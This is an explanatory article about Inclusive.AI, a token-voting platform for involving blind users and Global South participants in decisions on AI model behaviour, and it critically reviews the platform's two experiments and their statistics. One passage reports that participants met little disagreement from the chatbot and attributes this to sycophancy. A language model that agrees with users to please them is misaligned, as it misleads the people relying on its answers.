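# Inclusive.AI: decentralized voting to involve underserved groups in AI decisions

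## The 2023 grant, the platform and its voting rules

Inclusive.AI is a web platform on which people discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote on changes to it with tokens. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of California, Berkeley and Stanford University built it in 2023. They wanted to reach what they call underserved groups, people whom AI design tends to overlook. Their first experiment involved blind people in the United States and people in Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. A second experiment followed with US internet users. OpenAI funded the platform through a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI.

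OpenAI announced the program on May 25, 2023. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 each from OpenAI's nonprofit organization for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. The company defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide by a transparent method. Each winning team had to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants, release its code under an open-source license and publish a report by October 20. OpenAI planned to pick the winners by July 14, which left them about fourteen weeks. *Inclusive.AI*, the grant report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, lists 183 people in the experiment and another 56 in a pilot, fewer than the required 500.

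The teams' experiments were not binding on OpenAI, "at least for now", and the company wrote that the answers mattered less than better ways of arriving at them. Applicants could choose from a list of policy questions or bring their own. The Inclusive.AI team chose a listed question about whether an image generator, given a prompt such as "a CEO" or "a nurse" with no further detail, should show a varied range of people or much the same person every time. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams.

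Tanusree Sharma, then a doctoral candidate at Illinois, is the first author of the team's papers. Yang Wang, who works on privacy and security, and Yun Huang, who works on crowdsourcing and accessibility, were professors there. Dawn Song came from Berkeley, where she co-directs a center on decentralized intelligence, and Sunny Liu and Jeff Hancock came from Stanford's Social Media Lab. The project's web page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, describes the work as a collaboration with OpenAI, but OpenAI's part was to fund it. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), the journal article that came out of the grant, lists only university affiliations.

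### Why the team turned to DAOs

Researchers who want to know what disabled people or people in poorer countries expect of AI have mostly used interviews, surveys and focus groups. In their grant report Sharma and colleagues object that these methods produce neither consensus nor a regular flow of opinion. An interviewer collects views one at a time. The people interviewed don't hear each other's arguments, they don't settle anything together, and when the model changes six months later nobody asks them again. (Focus groups do let people argue, so the complaint about them is really that the arguing leads to no decision.)

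Their main example is Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers who tell them what is in front of their phone's camera. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe pictures automatically. The team says the service then stopped describing human faces and shapes without asking its users, and that blind people who had come to rely on it protested publicly. The reason for the change was privacy, but a blind user may well weigh privacy against usefulness differently from a sighted designer. The team argues that structured voting would have shown which way users leaned and how strongly, though it would have helped them only if the company had held the vote and followed the result.

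The team chose to use a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. A DAO is an online organization whose members vote with tokens and whose rules run partly as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Members make proposals, and in the purest version a program called a smart contract carries out the winning ones, for example by paying money from a common treasury. The first DAO, called The DAO, was a venture fund run by its investors, and hackers stole $50 million from it almost immediately.

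The team already knew the weaknesses of DAOs from its earlier study, *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), which examined ten of them through voting records, program code and interviews with organizers. One of the ten, CompoundDAO, had 32 very large token holders, or "whales", among 2,482 voting addresses. Members with more tokens also tended to vote more often, which made the imbalance worse. Power grew more concentrated over time in three DAOs that tied votes to capital, and less concentrated in Proof of Humanity, where each person had one vote. One interviewee asked whether an organization can call itself decentralized when three or four whales hold 51% of the power.

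The case for using DAOs in AI governance is stronger for their tools than for DAOs as a model of democracy. DAO software comes with proposals, voting tokens and a choice of counting rules, all of which a researcher can adjust. The Inclusive.AI team issued its own tokens, which could only be used for voting, so nobody could gain voting power through wealth. The team could also deliberately give some participants more voting power than others and ask people what they thought of it.

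### From sign-up to vote

Participants signed up with an email address, and a service called Web3Auth created a blockchain wallet for each of them in the background. Someone who had never used cryptocurrency could sign up without noticing the wallet. It gave each participant a blockchain address and a way to sign messages, so anyone could check that a vote came from that address.

Each participant then talked with an AI chatbot about what the team calls a value topic. In the first experiment, the participant looked at an image that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". The chatbot asked whether the participant would want the image presented differently, with yes, no and maybe as the options. Whatever the answer, it asked follow-up questions meant to turn a vague reaction into a definite preference. Participants could also ask the AI to explain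 the voting rule they would use.

Participants then moved to a discussion forum, where they could read and reply to posts from others in their experimental group. The team had used the pilot to prepare suggested topics for anyone who didn't know how to start.

The last step was a vote on a proposal to update the model, with four options: leave the model as it is, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests. Sharma and colleagues drew these options from what participants had told the chatbot and each other, but participants did not control the agenda. According to the report's limitations section, proposals in that round came from the "AI actors", and opening them to everyone was planned for later. Elsewhere, the report incorrectly states that everyone could propose as well as vote.

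### What the blockchain recorded

The team put the voting tokens on a blockchain and wrote two smart contracts, both called VoteToken, to credit them to each participant's wallet. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) report in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, the paper on the second experiment, that the system used Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. The chats and forum discussions ran through the team's own server.

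The team's papers give conflicting accounts of whether votes were recorded on a blockchain. Participants voted through Snapshot, a voting service widely used by DAOs, in which the team set up a separate "space" for each experimental group. The grant report describes Snapshot as a tool for off-chain governance, and Sharma and colleagues wrote in their earlier study of ten DAOs that it does not run on a blockchain. In the 2026 article, however, they write that they record votes and proposals on-chain and keep only the discussion off-chain.

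In the experiment, the tokens were most likely on-chain and the votes were most likely signed messages off-chain. The main evidence is how Snapshot works. According to Tally's *Snapshot polls*, a guide for DAO administrators, the service reads everyone's token balance from the blockchain at one moment to set the weight of each vote. Voters then sign messages off-chain, which avoids transaction fees, and the signed messages go into a decentralized file store. According to the 2024 paper, when a participant pressed the "Cast Vote" button, Web3Auth's software signed a message and passed it to Snapshot. Snapshot also has an on-chain version, Snapshot X, but it came later, according to *Snapshot*, the service's entry in the ethereum.org directory. The 2026 article mentions on-chain votes in a passage on how the platform could scale up, so that sentence probably describes a possible future design.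 The article reports the same votes as the 2023 report and mentions no change of system.

A signed message proves who cast a vote but does not force anyone to carry out the result. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, lists among the risks of off-chain voting that a DAO may not honor the vote, that parallel votes may run on several platforms, and that the records may sit in databases open to tampering.

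In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies could be combined, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write that Inclusive.AI and similar efforts did not meaningfully explore what a blockchain could add to AI governance "beyond serving as a vehicle for voting". They note that the voting methods DAOs use do not require a blockchain, and they find other uses more interesting. A blockchain could keep a permanent public history of the principles a developer has trained its model on. It could also hold a deposit that the developer forfeits unless it proves that it trained the model as the community decided. The second idea depends on ways of verifying how a model was trained, which are far from ready for the largest models.

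In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues defend using a blockchain on the grounds of transparency and pseudonymity. They argue that a public record protects what users said against interference and manipulation, and that in a DAO other people see a wallet address instead of a name. Both help when voters distrust whoever is counting. In the experiments, though, the researchers recruited the participants, issued the tokens, ran the server and wrote the ballot. Participants had to trust them anyway, and their pseudonyms hid them from one another more than from the research team. An ordinary website with a published list of votes would have served about as well. The argument for a blockchain would be stronger if OpenAI itself ran such a vote, since outsiders would want proof that the company had not adjusted the count.

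### Weighted and quadratic voting

The team compared two counting rules. Under both, a voter gets some tokens and divides them among the options in any proportion, including putting them all on one. Under **weighted voting**, every token counts as one vote. (The papers on the first experiment also call this "ranked" voting, although voters don't rank the options.) Under **quadratic voting**, the number of votes an option receives from a voter is the square root of the number of tokens that voter put on it, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 100 tokens give 10. The rule is called quadratic because *n* votes require *n*² tokens.

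Weighted voting was already common in DAOs, but *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) notes that quadratic voting had found few applications there despite great theoretical interest.

The team combined each rule with two ways of distributing tokens, which made four experimental groups. In the equal distribution, everyone received the same number. In the 20/80 distribution, a fifth of the participants received four fifths of the tokens, on average 16 times as many per person as the rest. The papers give opposing reasons for testing the unequal split. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues presented it as a simulation of real life, where early adopters have outsized influence. The 2026 article raises the concern that equal shares let a majority outvote a minority, so extra tokens might go to the people a feature matters to most, such as blind users of a tool for the visually impaired.

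Suppose five people share 500 tokens. One holds 400 and puts them all on option A, while the other four hold 25 each and put them all on option B. As in the 20/80 distribution, 20% of the voters hold 80% of the tokens. Weighted voting gives A 400 votes and B 100. Quadratic voting takes the square root of each person's tokens, so A gets √400 = 20 votes and B gets 4 × √25 = 20, a tie. The large holder has 16 times as many tokens as each small holder but only four times as many votes, so the four small holders together have as many votes as the large one.

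In another example, all five people have 100 tokens each. Two of them put everything on A. The other three like B and C equally and put 50 on each. Under weighted voting, A wins with 200 votes, against 150 each for B and C. Under quadratic voting, the same allocations put A last with 2 × √100 = 20 votes, while B and C each get 3 × √50, or about 21.2.

This happens because the rule takes the square root separately for each option, which favors people who spread their tokens. A voter with 100 tokens casts 10 votes by putting them all on one option, 14.1 by splitting them evenly between two, and 20 by splitting them evenly among four. So quadratic voting strengthens small holders when tokens are unequal, but when tokens are equal, it gives a minority that concentrates on one option less influence than weighted voting does.

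That fits poorly with quadratic voting's reputation, which the team repeats, for protecting minorities with strong feelings. The reputation comes from comparing it with one person, one vote. Suppose five people with 100 tokens each must decide a yes-or-no question that two of them care about strongly. The other three lean mildly the other way and would rather save most of their tokens for other questions. With one vote each, the majority wins 3 to 2. Under quadratic voting, the two put in all their tokens and get 20 votes, while the three put in 25 tokens each and get 15, so the minority wins. But weighted voting would have given the minority a bigger win, 200 to 75. The minority benefits from being free to put many tokens on one question. Both rules allow that, and the square root in quadratic voting only reduces the benefit.

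Sharma and colleagues write in the 2026 article that quadratic voting let marginalized participants affect decisions significantly more than one-person-one-vote would have. None of the four groups used one-person-one-vote, so the experiment cannot support the claim.

The mild majority in the example could spend its tokens on something else, but on Inclusive.AI it could have spent them only on other options on the same ballot, because each group voted on a single proposal and leftover tokens were worthless. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) distinguishes quadratic voting from "square-root voting", an adaptation to token governance that computes each participant's voting power once, for a single decision. The platform's rule resembles square-root voting, except that it takes the root separately for each option.

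Snapshot also adds a step to the count that the team's definition leaves out. According to Snapshot's *Voting types*, the service adds up the square roots for each option, squares each total, and then scales the results so that they sum to the tokens in play. Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so the winners and ties above don't change, but it widens the margins. After squaring, the first example is still a tie, at 400 each. In the second, A has 400 and B and C have 450 each, so their lead over A grows from 6% to 12.5%.

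### Many accounts, one voter

The square root limits the power of large holders, but it also gives them a reason to cheat by splitting their tokens across accounts. In the earlier example, the person with 400 tokens had 20 votes for A, which only tied with B. That person could open 16 accounts and put 25 tokens in each. Each account would yield 5 votes, giving A 80. In Snapshot's squared tally, A's score would rise from 400 to 6,400, while B's would stay at 400. Splitting tokens evenly over *n* accounts multiplies the votes by √*n*. Under weighted voting, splitting tokens gains nothing, because 400 tokens give 400 votes however many wallets they are in.

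Voting through many accounts to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, and Snapshot warns that anyone using its quadratic method needs a defense against it. Someone with many tokens can get the same effect with real accomplices, for example by lending tokens to 15 friends. In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues concede that quadratic voting creates an incentive for a black market in votes, and that such a market is hard to suppress.

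A simpler problem for an open version of Inclusive.AI would be fake accounts. The platform asked for only an email address at sign-up and gave tokens to each participant, so someone with a second address could get a second set of tokens and more influence under either voting rule. OpenAI had said in its call for applications that it would look for measures against fake accounts. The team lists the threat as a limitation and suggests biometrics, physical ID checks or reputation scores as remedies. In the experiments, the researchers screened participants, which kept the problem small but would be hard to do for a public vote on ChatGPT. ID checks would also reduce the anonymity that the team considers one of the attractions of using a DAO.

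## The first experiment: voting on stereotypes in AI-generated images

The team ran its first experiment in 2023, described it in the grant report, and published a revised account in the journal *Scientific Reports* on March 3, 2026. Image generators often show nurses as women and CEOs as men, and the team wanted to know what underserved groups would want done about it. Participants discussed DALL-E's image of a nurse helping a CEO, first with the chatbot and then with each other, and divided their tokens among the four options for updating the model.

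The platform randomly assigned each person to only one of the four combinations of voting rule and token distribution, so any comparison between rules is between different groups of people.

### Who took part

The first round involved 102 people from Global South countries, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The second involved 75 blind people living in the United States. Sharma and colleagues recruited both groups through their own contacts, who passed the invitation on, and through a Facebook page and direct messages. Participants had to be at least 18, use a generative AI tool and belong to one of the two groups. Each received a $40 Amazon gift card for about an hour's work.

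Recruiting through acquaintances and Facebook cannot ensure that participants reflect the demographic proportions of blind users and people from the Global South. In the 2026 article, the team nevertheless describes them as "mini-publics" that do. About 73% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, 77% were under 35, and 52% used an AI assistant almost every day. Participants also had to be AI users, which excluded many of the people whom AI design overlooks most. The pay of $40 an hour is high for much of the Global South and may have led some participants to give kinder ratings.

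The reported number of participants varies by document. In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues count 183, with 81 in the second round. The 2026 article gives 177, and the team doesn't explain the difference. Both documents give the same demographic percentages to two decimal places, and those percentages fit a sample of 184. The number is 235 on the project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, in the abstract of a December 2023 talk by Sharma and colleagues, and in Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* (2023), the team's application for further money on a crowdfunding platform. Adding the 56 people from the pilot to 183 or 177 gives 239 or 233, not 235. Dropouts and unfinished surveys may explain the smaller gaps.

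It is also unclear where the first-round participants lived. About 57% of the whole sample identified with the Democratic or Republican party, although more than half was supposed to come from the Global South. The survey may have listed only American parties, or some participants from the Global South may have moved to the United States. The article's introduction calls all 177 people "US internet users", but that is probably a mistake, since the team's paper on the second experiment has almost the same sentence.

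### How participants divided their tokens

For each participant, the team calculated what percentage of the tokens went to each option. It then averaged these percentages within each group:

| Group | People | Leave as is | Use user information | Track preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1: Global South** | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
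| Quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| **Round 2: blind people in the US** | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Weighted, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Few participants wanted to leave the model alone. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the voting rule affected how participants split their tokens among the four options, using MANOVA (multivariate analysis of variance), which checks whether groups differ on several measurements considered together. In the first round, the difference between the rules was statistically significant (p = 0.022), meaning that a difference this large would appear only about 2% of the time if the rule had no effect. Participants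 gave "use additional user information" roughly 15% of their tokens under quadratic voting and 27% under weighted voting. In the second round, the difference between the rules was not significant (p = 0.37), and the gap for that option shrank to about 2 percentage points.

The team doesn't explain why quadratic voting would make that one option less popular. Part of the difference may come from missing data. The average shares in the first-round groups add up to only 84% to 93%, and neither document explains the rest. If everyone had used all their tokens, an 11-point drop for one option would mean an 11-point gain for the others. The others gained less than 6 points in total, which offsets only about half of the drop.

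Token distribution had no significant effect on the choices in either round (p = 0.63 and p = 0.40). The article describes the effect as significant in the second round, based on a further analysis that let the effect vary with the voting rule, but that analysis gave p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because of how the team coded the variables, this p-value applies only to the comparison between the two weighted-voting groups, 36 people in all. In those groups, flags or tags got 41% with equal tokens and 22% with the 20/80 distribution. This large gap could be real, but a test of whether the distribution mattered more under weighted than under quadratic voting gave p = 0.22.

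### Whether the rules changed the winner

In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues state that different voting configurations led to different winning options. They show the official tallies in a chart but don't name any group's winner in the text. The average shares don't obviously support their claim. In the first round, "track and apply user preferences" leads in all four groups. In the second, flags or tags lead in three groups and tracking leads in the fourth.

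The claim could still be true, because the averages count every participant equally and the vote did not. In the 20/80 groups, about four or five people held 80% of the tokens. If the five large holders in the first round's weighted group of 25 had equal amounts, any three of them could have put 48% of all the tokens on one option, though those three people count for only 12% of the average in the table. Quadratic voting also takes square roots before adding, so its winner may not be the option with the highest average share either. The table identifies the winner with any confidence only for the two groups with weighted voting and equal tokens, where it points to tracking in the first round and flags or tags in the second. Those two groups used the same rule, so the difference between their results comes from the voters.

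Even if the official winners differed, that would be weak evidence, because each combination of rule and distribution produced just one vote per round. With four or five people holding most of the power, the result depended heavily on who happened to receive the tokens. A better test would be to count the same ballots under both rules and see whether the winner changes. MANOVA can't show this, because it tests for differences in how people filled in their ballots, not in how the platform counted them.

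### How democratic the vote felt

The team mainly wanted to know how participants perceived the process. Participants rated the whole experience on three survey questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were 6.23 for how enjoyable or meaningful they found it and 5.80 for how much they trusted the process to determine what counts as stereotypical bias in a way that reflects public consensus. The average was 6.14 for how strongly they believed their contributions would be used appropriately in designing the model, although OpenAI had made no commitment to use them.

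These averages are the same in both documents, although one reports 183 participants and the other 177. They match the published percentages only if about 138 people answered. If the 39 or more who didn't answer had lost interest, the true averages would be lower.

Most of the other questions used a scale from 1 to 5. Some were V-Dem measures, adapted from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates how democratic countries are. They covered ten aspects of democracy, such as electoral democracy, participatory democracy, civil liberties and political equality. For most of these aspects, Sharma and colleagues printed the questions from the second experiment. Participants rated whether the vote was free and fair for electoral democracy, and whether they felt free to express opinions about the model without fear for civil liberties. One question on political equality was whether wealthy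 people have more political influence than ordinary citizens, which a vote about an image generator was unlikely to change.

In the first experiment, participants who used quadratic voting rated their method 0.39 points fairer than those who used weighted voting (p = 0.037). They also gave lower ratings for participatory democracy (by 0.22, p = 0.044) and civil liberties (by 0.20, p = 0.022). In the article's discussion, Sharma and colleagues emphasize the gain in fairness and don't return to the losses. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Everyone had the same kind of chat and forum, so a square root in the counting is unlikely to have made people feel less free to speak, yet the evidence for the loss in civil liberties is, if anything, slightly stronger than the evidence for the gain in fairness.

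Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens highest on whether the method was meaningful for including their voice. Equal tokens raised this rating by 0.62 points more under quadratic voting than under weighted voting (p = 0.003). The effect on ratings of deliberative democracy was similar (0.60, p = 0.033). The team recommends this combination mainly because of these two results.

The survey produced 23 ratings of the process, 13 from single questions and ten from the V-Dem aspects. The team tested each for the effect of the voting rule, the effect of the token distribution and the interaction of the two, which makes about 69 tests. If nothing had any effect, three or four of them would still come out below 0.05 by chance, and the team mentions no correction for this. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0007, and neither the fairness result nor the voice result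 meets that threshold. One other result probably does. People with equal tokens were 0.97 points less inclined to think the distribution could produce unexpected outcomes, which makes sense, since a few large token holders could swing the vote in the other groups.

Some results also have the wrong sign. According to the article, participants with equal tokens found the process more decisive and better at maintaining order, but the coefficients are −0.43 and −0.31, which mean lower scores. The article also reports that quadratic voting was better at maintaining order, but that coefficient is −0.33. Reverse scoring might explain this, because the second experiment's survey asks whether the process was "indecisive", where a low score is good. But the grant report gives the first experiment's wording as "decisive", and the question about order is positive in both surveys. The team also presents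 the equal-token averages of 4.12 for decisiveness and 3.93 for order as high ratings, which they would not be if low scores were good. These three results can't be used as evidence either way until someone checks the scoring against the raw data.

The comparison between equal and unequal tokens has another problem. Four fifths of the people in the 20/80 groups held fewer tokens than the rest, and the team averaged everyone's ratings together. So the lower scores for unequal tokens may mostly reflect people's dislike of having less power than others. Participants might judge unequal tokens differently if the extra ones went to the people a feature matters to most, as the team had suggested, particularly if someone explained the reason.

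### What participants said about stereotypes

Participants in both rounds were not very concerned about stereotypes. Many thought that an image of a female nurse was accurate. One American said that 86% of nurses are women and wanted the AI to challenge the stereotype only when asked. A participant from the Global South said that all the nurses in their country were women, "so AI is right in my response". A few thought, on ethical grounds, that representation should take priority over statistics.

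Many participants wanted to choose from several images per prompt and to edit parts of an image afterwards, but the ballot included neither option. It also left out the question the team had taken from OpenAI's list, about how varied the people in such images should be. Two of the four options would have tailored images to the individual user, and in the first round the most popular one was to track people's preferences. Yet some participants worried that heavy personalization would invade their privacy or narrow their exposure to other cultures. The vote therefore shows which of four technical changes people preferred, but gives only a rough idea of what they thought about stereotypes.

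The team also found differences between the rounds. Global South participants accepted a "middle ground", with some variety but not enough to confuse people. Several paid attention to social norms, and one thought it odd for a nurse to stand so close to a CEO who wasn't a patient. American participants wanted the AI to be either fully accurate or open about its errors. The article's discussion section describes this as a lower tolerance among Americans for showing nurses as women, but the quotations in the results contradict that description.

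Nationality may not explain whatever differences there were between the two groups. All the Americans in the experiment were blind, while the team recruited the Global South participants without regard to sight. A blind person who relies on AI to describe the world has a special reason to insist on accuracy. The team would have needed sighted Americans or blind people from the Global South to separate the effects of nationality and blindness. The article's account of the procedure also doesn't explain how blind participants learned what was in the image.

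Participants wrote more considered replies and argued more on the forum with other people than in their chats with the chatbot, where they offered scattered opinions and met little disagreement. The team suggests that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, may explain the difference. In exit interviews, people said the discussion helped them understand other views, but many said they had still voted according to their own preferences. The team had no group that voted without discussion, so it can't tell how many votes the forum changed.

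Some participants doubted that the vote would matter. In the 2026 article, one is "skeptical that developers will do the right thing" because of commercial pressure, lack of time or indifference to disabled users. In the 2023 report, the same comment mentions developers "influenced by others" and "time limits", but not commercial needs. Other quotations also differ between the two versions. For example, a participant who praised quadratic voting in the report adds in the article that it "treated everyone equally and no one had special influence". The team may have gone back to fuller responses or tidied the language, but the quotations are better read as paraphrases than as exact words.

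### Comparisons the experiment did not make

Sharma and colleagues conclude that governance through a DAO can increase satisfaction and fairness compared with decisions by a few AI companies. The experiment had no comparison group to support this, or their claim about one person, one vote. They also say the high V-Dem ratings confirm that the process was democratic. The ratings show that participants felt it was, but people can enjoy a vote even when someone else wrote the options and nobody has to follow the result.

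The experiment also could not show whether quadratic voting protects minorities, because blind participants voted only with other blind participants and so were never a minority. Sharma describes the aim as balancing "majority rule and minority protection" in *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, an article from Penn State, where Sharma now works. A direct test would put blind and sighted people in the same vote, on a feature that matters more to blind people, and check how often each voting rule gave the blind voters what they wanted.

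The team acknowledges several limitations. Its instructions for group discussions were static, and it suggests that an impartial AI facilitator could help people understand each other. Malicious participants could steer a discussion with misleading or abusive posts. Filters might catch some of these posts but could also censor legitimate ones. The team also warns that quadratic voting may give small groups more influence than their share of the population justifies, and that a different mix of participants might reach different decisions. It proposes that later work compare the platform with company moderation, expert audits and crowd voting without discussion.

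In the crowdfunding application, the team planned to move the platform out of the laboratory and let users report problems with AI models. It also wanted a "proof of personhood", a way to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Because the first experiment had covered only image generation, the team intended to try more divisive subjects, including vaccines, immigration and presidential campaigns.

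## The second experiment: how AI should interpret political video

The second experiment used a more divisive subject, a 2020 presidential debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The team had GPT-4 describe a six-minute clip from its video frames and subtitles, and asked 114 US internet users how the AI should describe such videos in future. Sharma, Potter and colleagues posted the results in October 2024 in *From Experts to the Public*. A shorter version, *Aligning AI with Public Values*, followed in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and omits some of the statistics.

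The team first interviewed ten American journalists and media scholars found through personal contacts. Each interpreted a debate video and then commented on ChatGPT's summary of it. The interviews helped the team set criteria for the experiment's clip, which had to be topical, include opposing views, give enough context and come from a reliable source. The team drew the ballot's four options from a pilot with 20 people.

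Participants came from CloudResearch, a service that recruits people for online studies, and received $30 for about an hour's work. They told the chatbot whether they found GPT-4's interpretation useful, discussed it in a live group chat, and voted during a 48-hour window. The platform again randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations of voting rule and token distribution.

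### How participants voted

The table gives the average share of tokens that participants in each group put on each option:

| Group | People | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

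The option "More specific facts" had the largest share in every group, followed by analysis of the speakers' emotions. The voting rule made little difference, as no option's share differed by more than three percentage points between quadratic and weighted voting when the two token distributions were combined. Yet in the abstract of the conference version, Sharma and colleagues write that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". They report no significance test for this claim, and their results section describes the top two choices as consistent across both methods.

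They also argue that the large token holders in the 20/80 groups influenced the outcome, because the gap between emotions and the feedback loop narrowed there, from about 10 points to 7. But people's allocations varied so much that a 3-point change could easily be chance. These averages again ignore how many tokens each person held, so large holders could still have changed an official result, most easily in the quadratic 20/80 group, where facts led emotions by only 2 points.

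### Journalists and the public

According to both versions, the journalists emphasized emotion and narrative, while the public preferred factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality. One journalist found ChatGPT's summary correct but thought it left out the conflict and the personal attacks. The journalist would have built the story around these, since "most people seem to prefer showmanship". Others thought the summary lacked the speakers' tone or background on the debate, although one thought it would help viewers who don't follow politics.

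The contrast between the public and the journalists is weaker than it sounds. The journalists never voted, and much of what they said was about how they would write up a debate as news rather than what an AI summary should contain. The public gave between a quarter and a third of its tokens to emotion analysis, and people complained in the group chats that the summary left out the interruptions and the anger. The journalists cared a great deal about fact-checking. In their discussion section, Sharma and colleagues list fact-checking and context among the things both groups wanted.

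The winning option, "more specific facts", also hid a disagreement about whether the AI should check the candidates' claims at all. One participant wanted the summary to follow a claim by Trump with what research had found, while another warned that "even fact-checkers can be biased". Some wanted the AI to acknowledge how badly Trump had behaved toward the moderator, and someone else thought the summary already leaned toward Obamacare. All of them could vote for the winning option, whether they meant exact quotations, party affiliations or corrections. A developer who followed the vote would still have to decide alone whether the AI should check claims, which is the politically difficult question.

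### How democratic it felt this time

Participants again rated the process highly, with the four groups averaging 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5. Sharma and colleagues present these averages as evidence of general satisfaction in the conference version, but only as ratings of how well the vote maintained order in the longer version. They also call quadratic voting particularly effective at maintaining order in the longer version, although the group with quadratic voting and equal tokens had the lowest average.

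People with equal tokens rated political equality 0.81 points higher than people in the 20/80 groups (p < 0.001). This is the best-supported result, but it is unsurprising. Quadratic voting also raised ratings of political equality by 0.49 points (p = 0.037) and of liberal democracy by 0.25 (p = 0.036). The conference version repeats both claims about quadratic voting in its abstract but omits the coefficients from its results section. The team tested at least 19 ratings, so the two results for quadratic voting could again be due to chance.

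Participants also rated whether the token distribution "would not result in unexpected outcome". Quadratic voting raised this rating by 0.48 points (p = 0.013), equal tokens raised it by 0.40 (p = 0.038), and the interaction of the two was 1.15 (p = 0.002). These numbers imply that participants who had both were about a point more confident than the other three groups, which hardly differed from one another. The result may be real, but the arithmetic of the rules doesn't explain it. Equal tokens should reassure people most under weighted voting, because quadratic voting already limits large holders.

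Ratings also correlated with participants' attitudes to AI. Those who trusted AI companies more gave higher scores for deliberative democracy (correlation 0.44), and those who believed AI would not intentionally harm them gave higher scores for participatory democracy (0.46). High scores may therefore partly reflect existing attitudes to AI, although a good experience on the platform could also have raised participants' trust.

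### Why the two experiments disagree about liberal democracy

Quadratic voting had lowered ratings of liberal democracy by 0.21 points in the image experiment (p = 0.059; Sharma et al., 2026), but it raised them by 0.25 points in the video experiment. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, is almost exactly zero.

Chance alone is a less plausible explanation than the two middling p-values suggest. If both surveys used the same questions and scale, and the true effect was the same in both, the estimates would differ by at least 0.47 points only about 0.4% of the time. But liberal democracy was one of ten V-Dem ratings, and it stands out because it changed sign. The chance that at least one of the ten would differ this much is about 4%.

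The topic could explain the change. Liberal democracy, in V-Dem's sense, means protecting individuals and minorities from the state and from the majority. People who had just been arguing about Trump and Biden may have thought of the other party as the majority to fear, and quadratic voting has a reputation for protecting minorities. The sample could explain the change equally well, because the first experiment involved blind Americans and people from the Global South. Payment, recruitment and the form of the discussion also changed, so the comparison can't separate the effects of any of these. A scoring error is also possible, because several coefficients in the first experiment have the wrong sign. The team could easily test part of this by publishing the first experiment's ratings separately for its two rounds. If blind Americans and Global South participants reacted differently to the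 same topic, the sample would be the better explanation.

The effect on political equality is more consistent across the two experiments. Quadratic voting raised it by 0.26 points in the first (p = 0.058) and by 0.49 in the second. Pooling the two gives an increase of about 0.32 points (p ≈ 0.007). This is the best-supported benefit of quadratic voting in the team's V-Dem data, but it would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

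### Participants who were not underserved

For the second experiment, the team recruited adults living in the United States who used a generative AI tool, whether or not they belonged to an underserved group. About 51% were Democrats and 22% Republicans, and none were over 54. They were less educated than the underserved participants in the first experiment, with about 56% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 73%.

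According to *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, the project originally aimed to empower groups such as people with disabilities in decisions about AI. The second experiment can't show whether the platform does that. Testing it on the general public makes sense, because any real vote about ChatGPT would include everyone. But the team did not examine what happens to a small group in a large electorate, which is the important question for such a vote.

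The experiment included a minority, 25 Republicans, whose preferences could have been used to test quadratic voting. Compared with Democrats, they leaned away from "more specific facts" (p = 0.084) and toward the feedback loop (p = 0.054). Neither difference is significant, and about six Republicans per group is too few for firm conclusions. Still, recounting everyone's ballots under both rules would show whether quadratic voting brought the Republicans any closer to what they wanted. The published analysis instead compares participants' attitudes by party. Republicans felt more strongly than Democrats that they could help shape AI models (by 0.52 points, p = 0.007), but Republicans and independents also worried about complexity, outside influence and what developers would do after the vote.

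### What became of the follow-up plans

The team had already set out its next steps in a crowdfunding application submitted to Gitcoin on November 22, 2023. The application won approval for a round that funded governance research, but the project's Gitcoin page lists $38.77 in crowdfunding, from zero people. Sharma and Wang had two new partners from the University of Illinois Chicago: Chris Kanich, who works on web security and algorithmic fairness, and Joel Miller, a doctoral student who had worked on the theory of plural quadratic voting.

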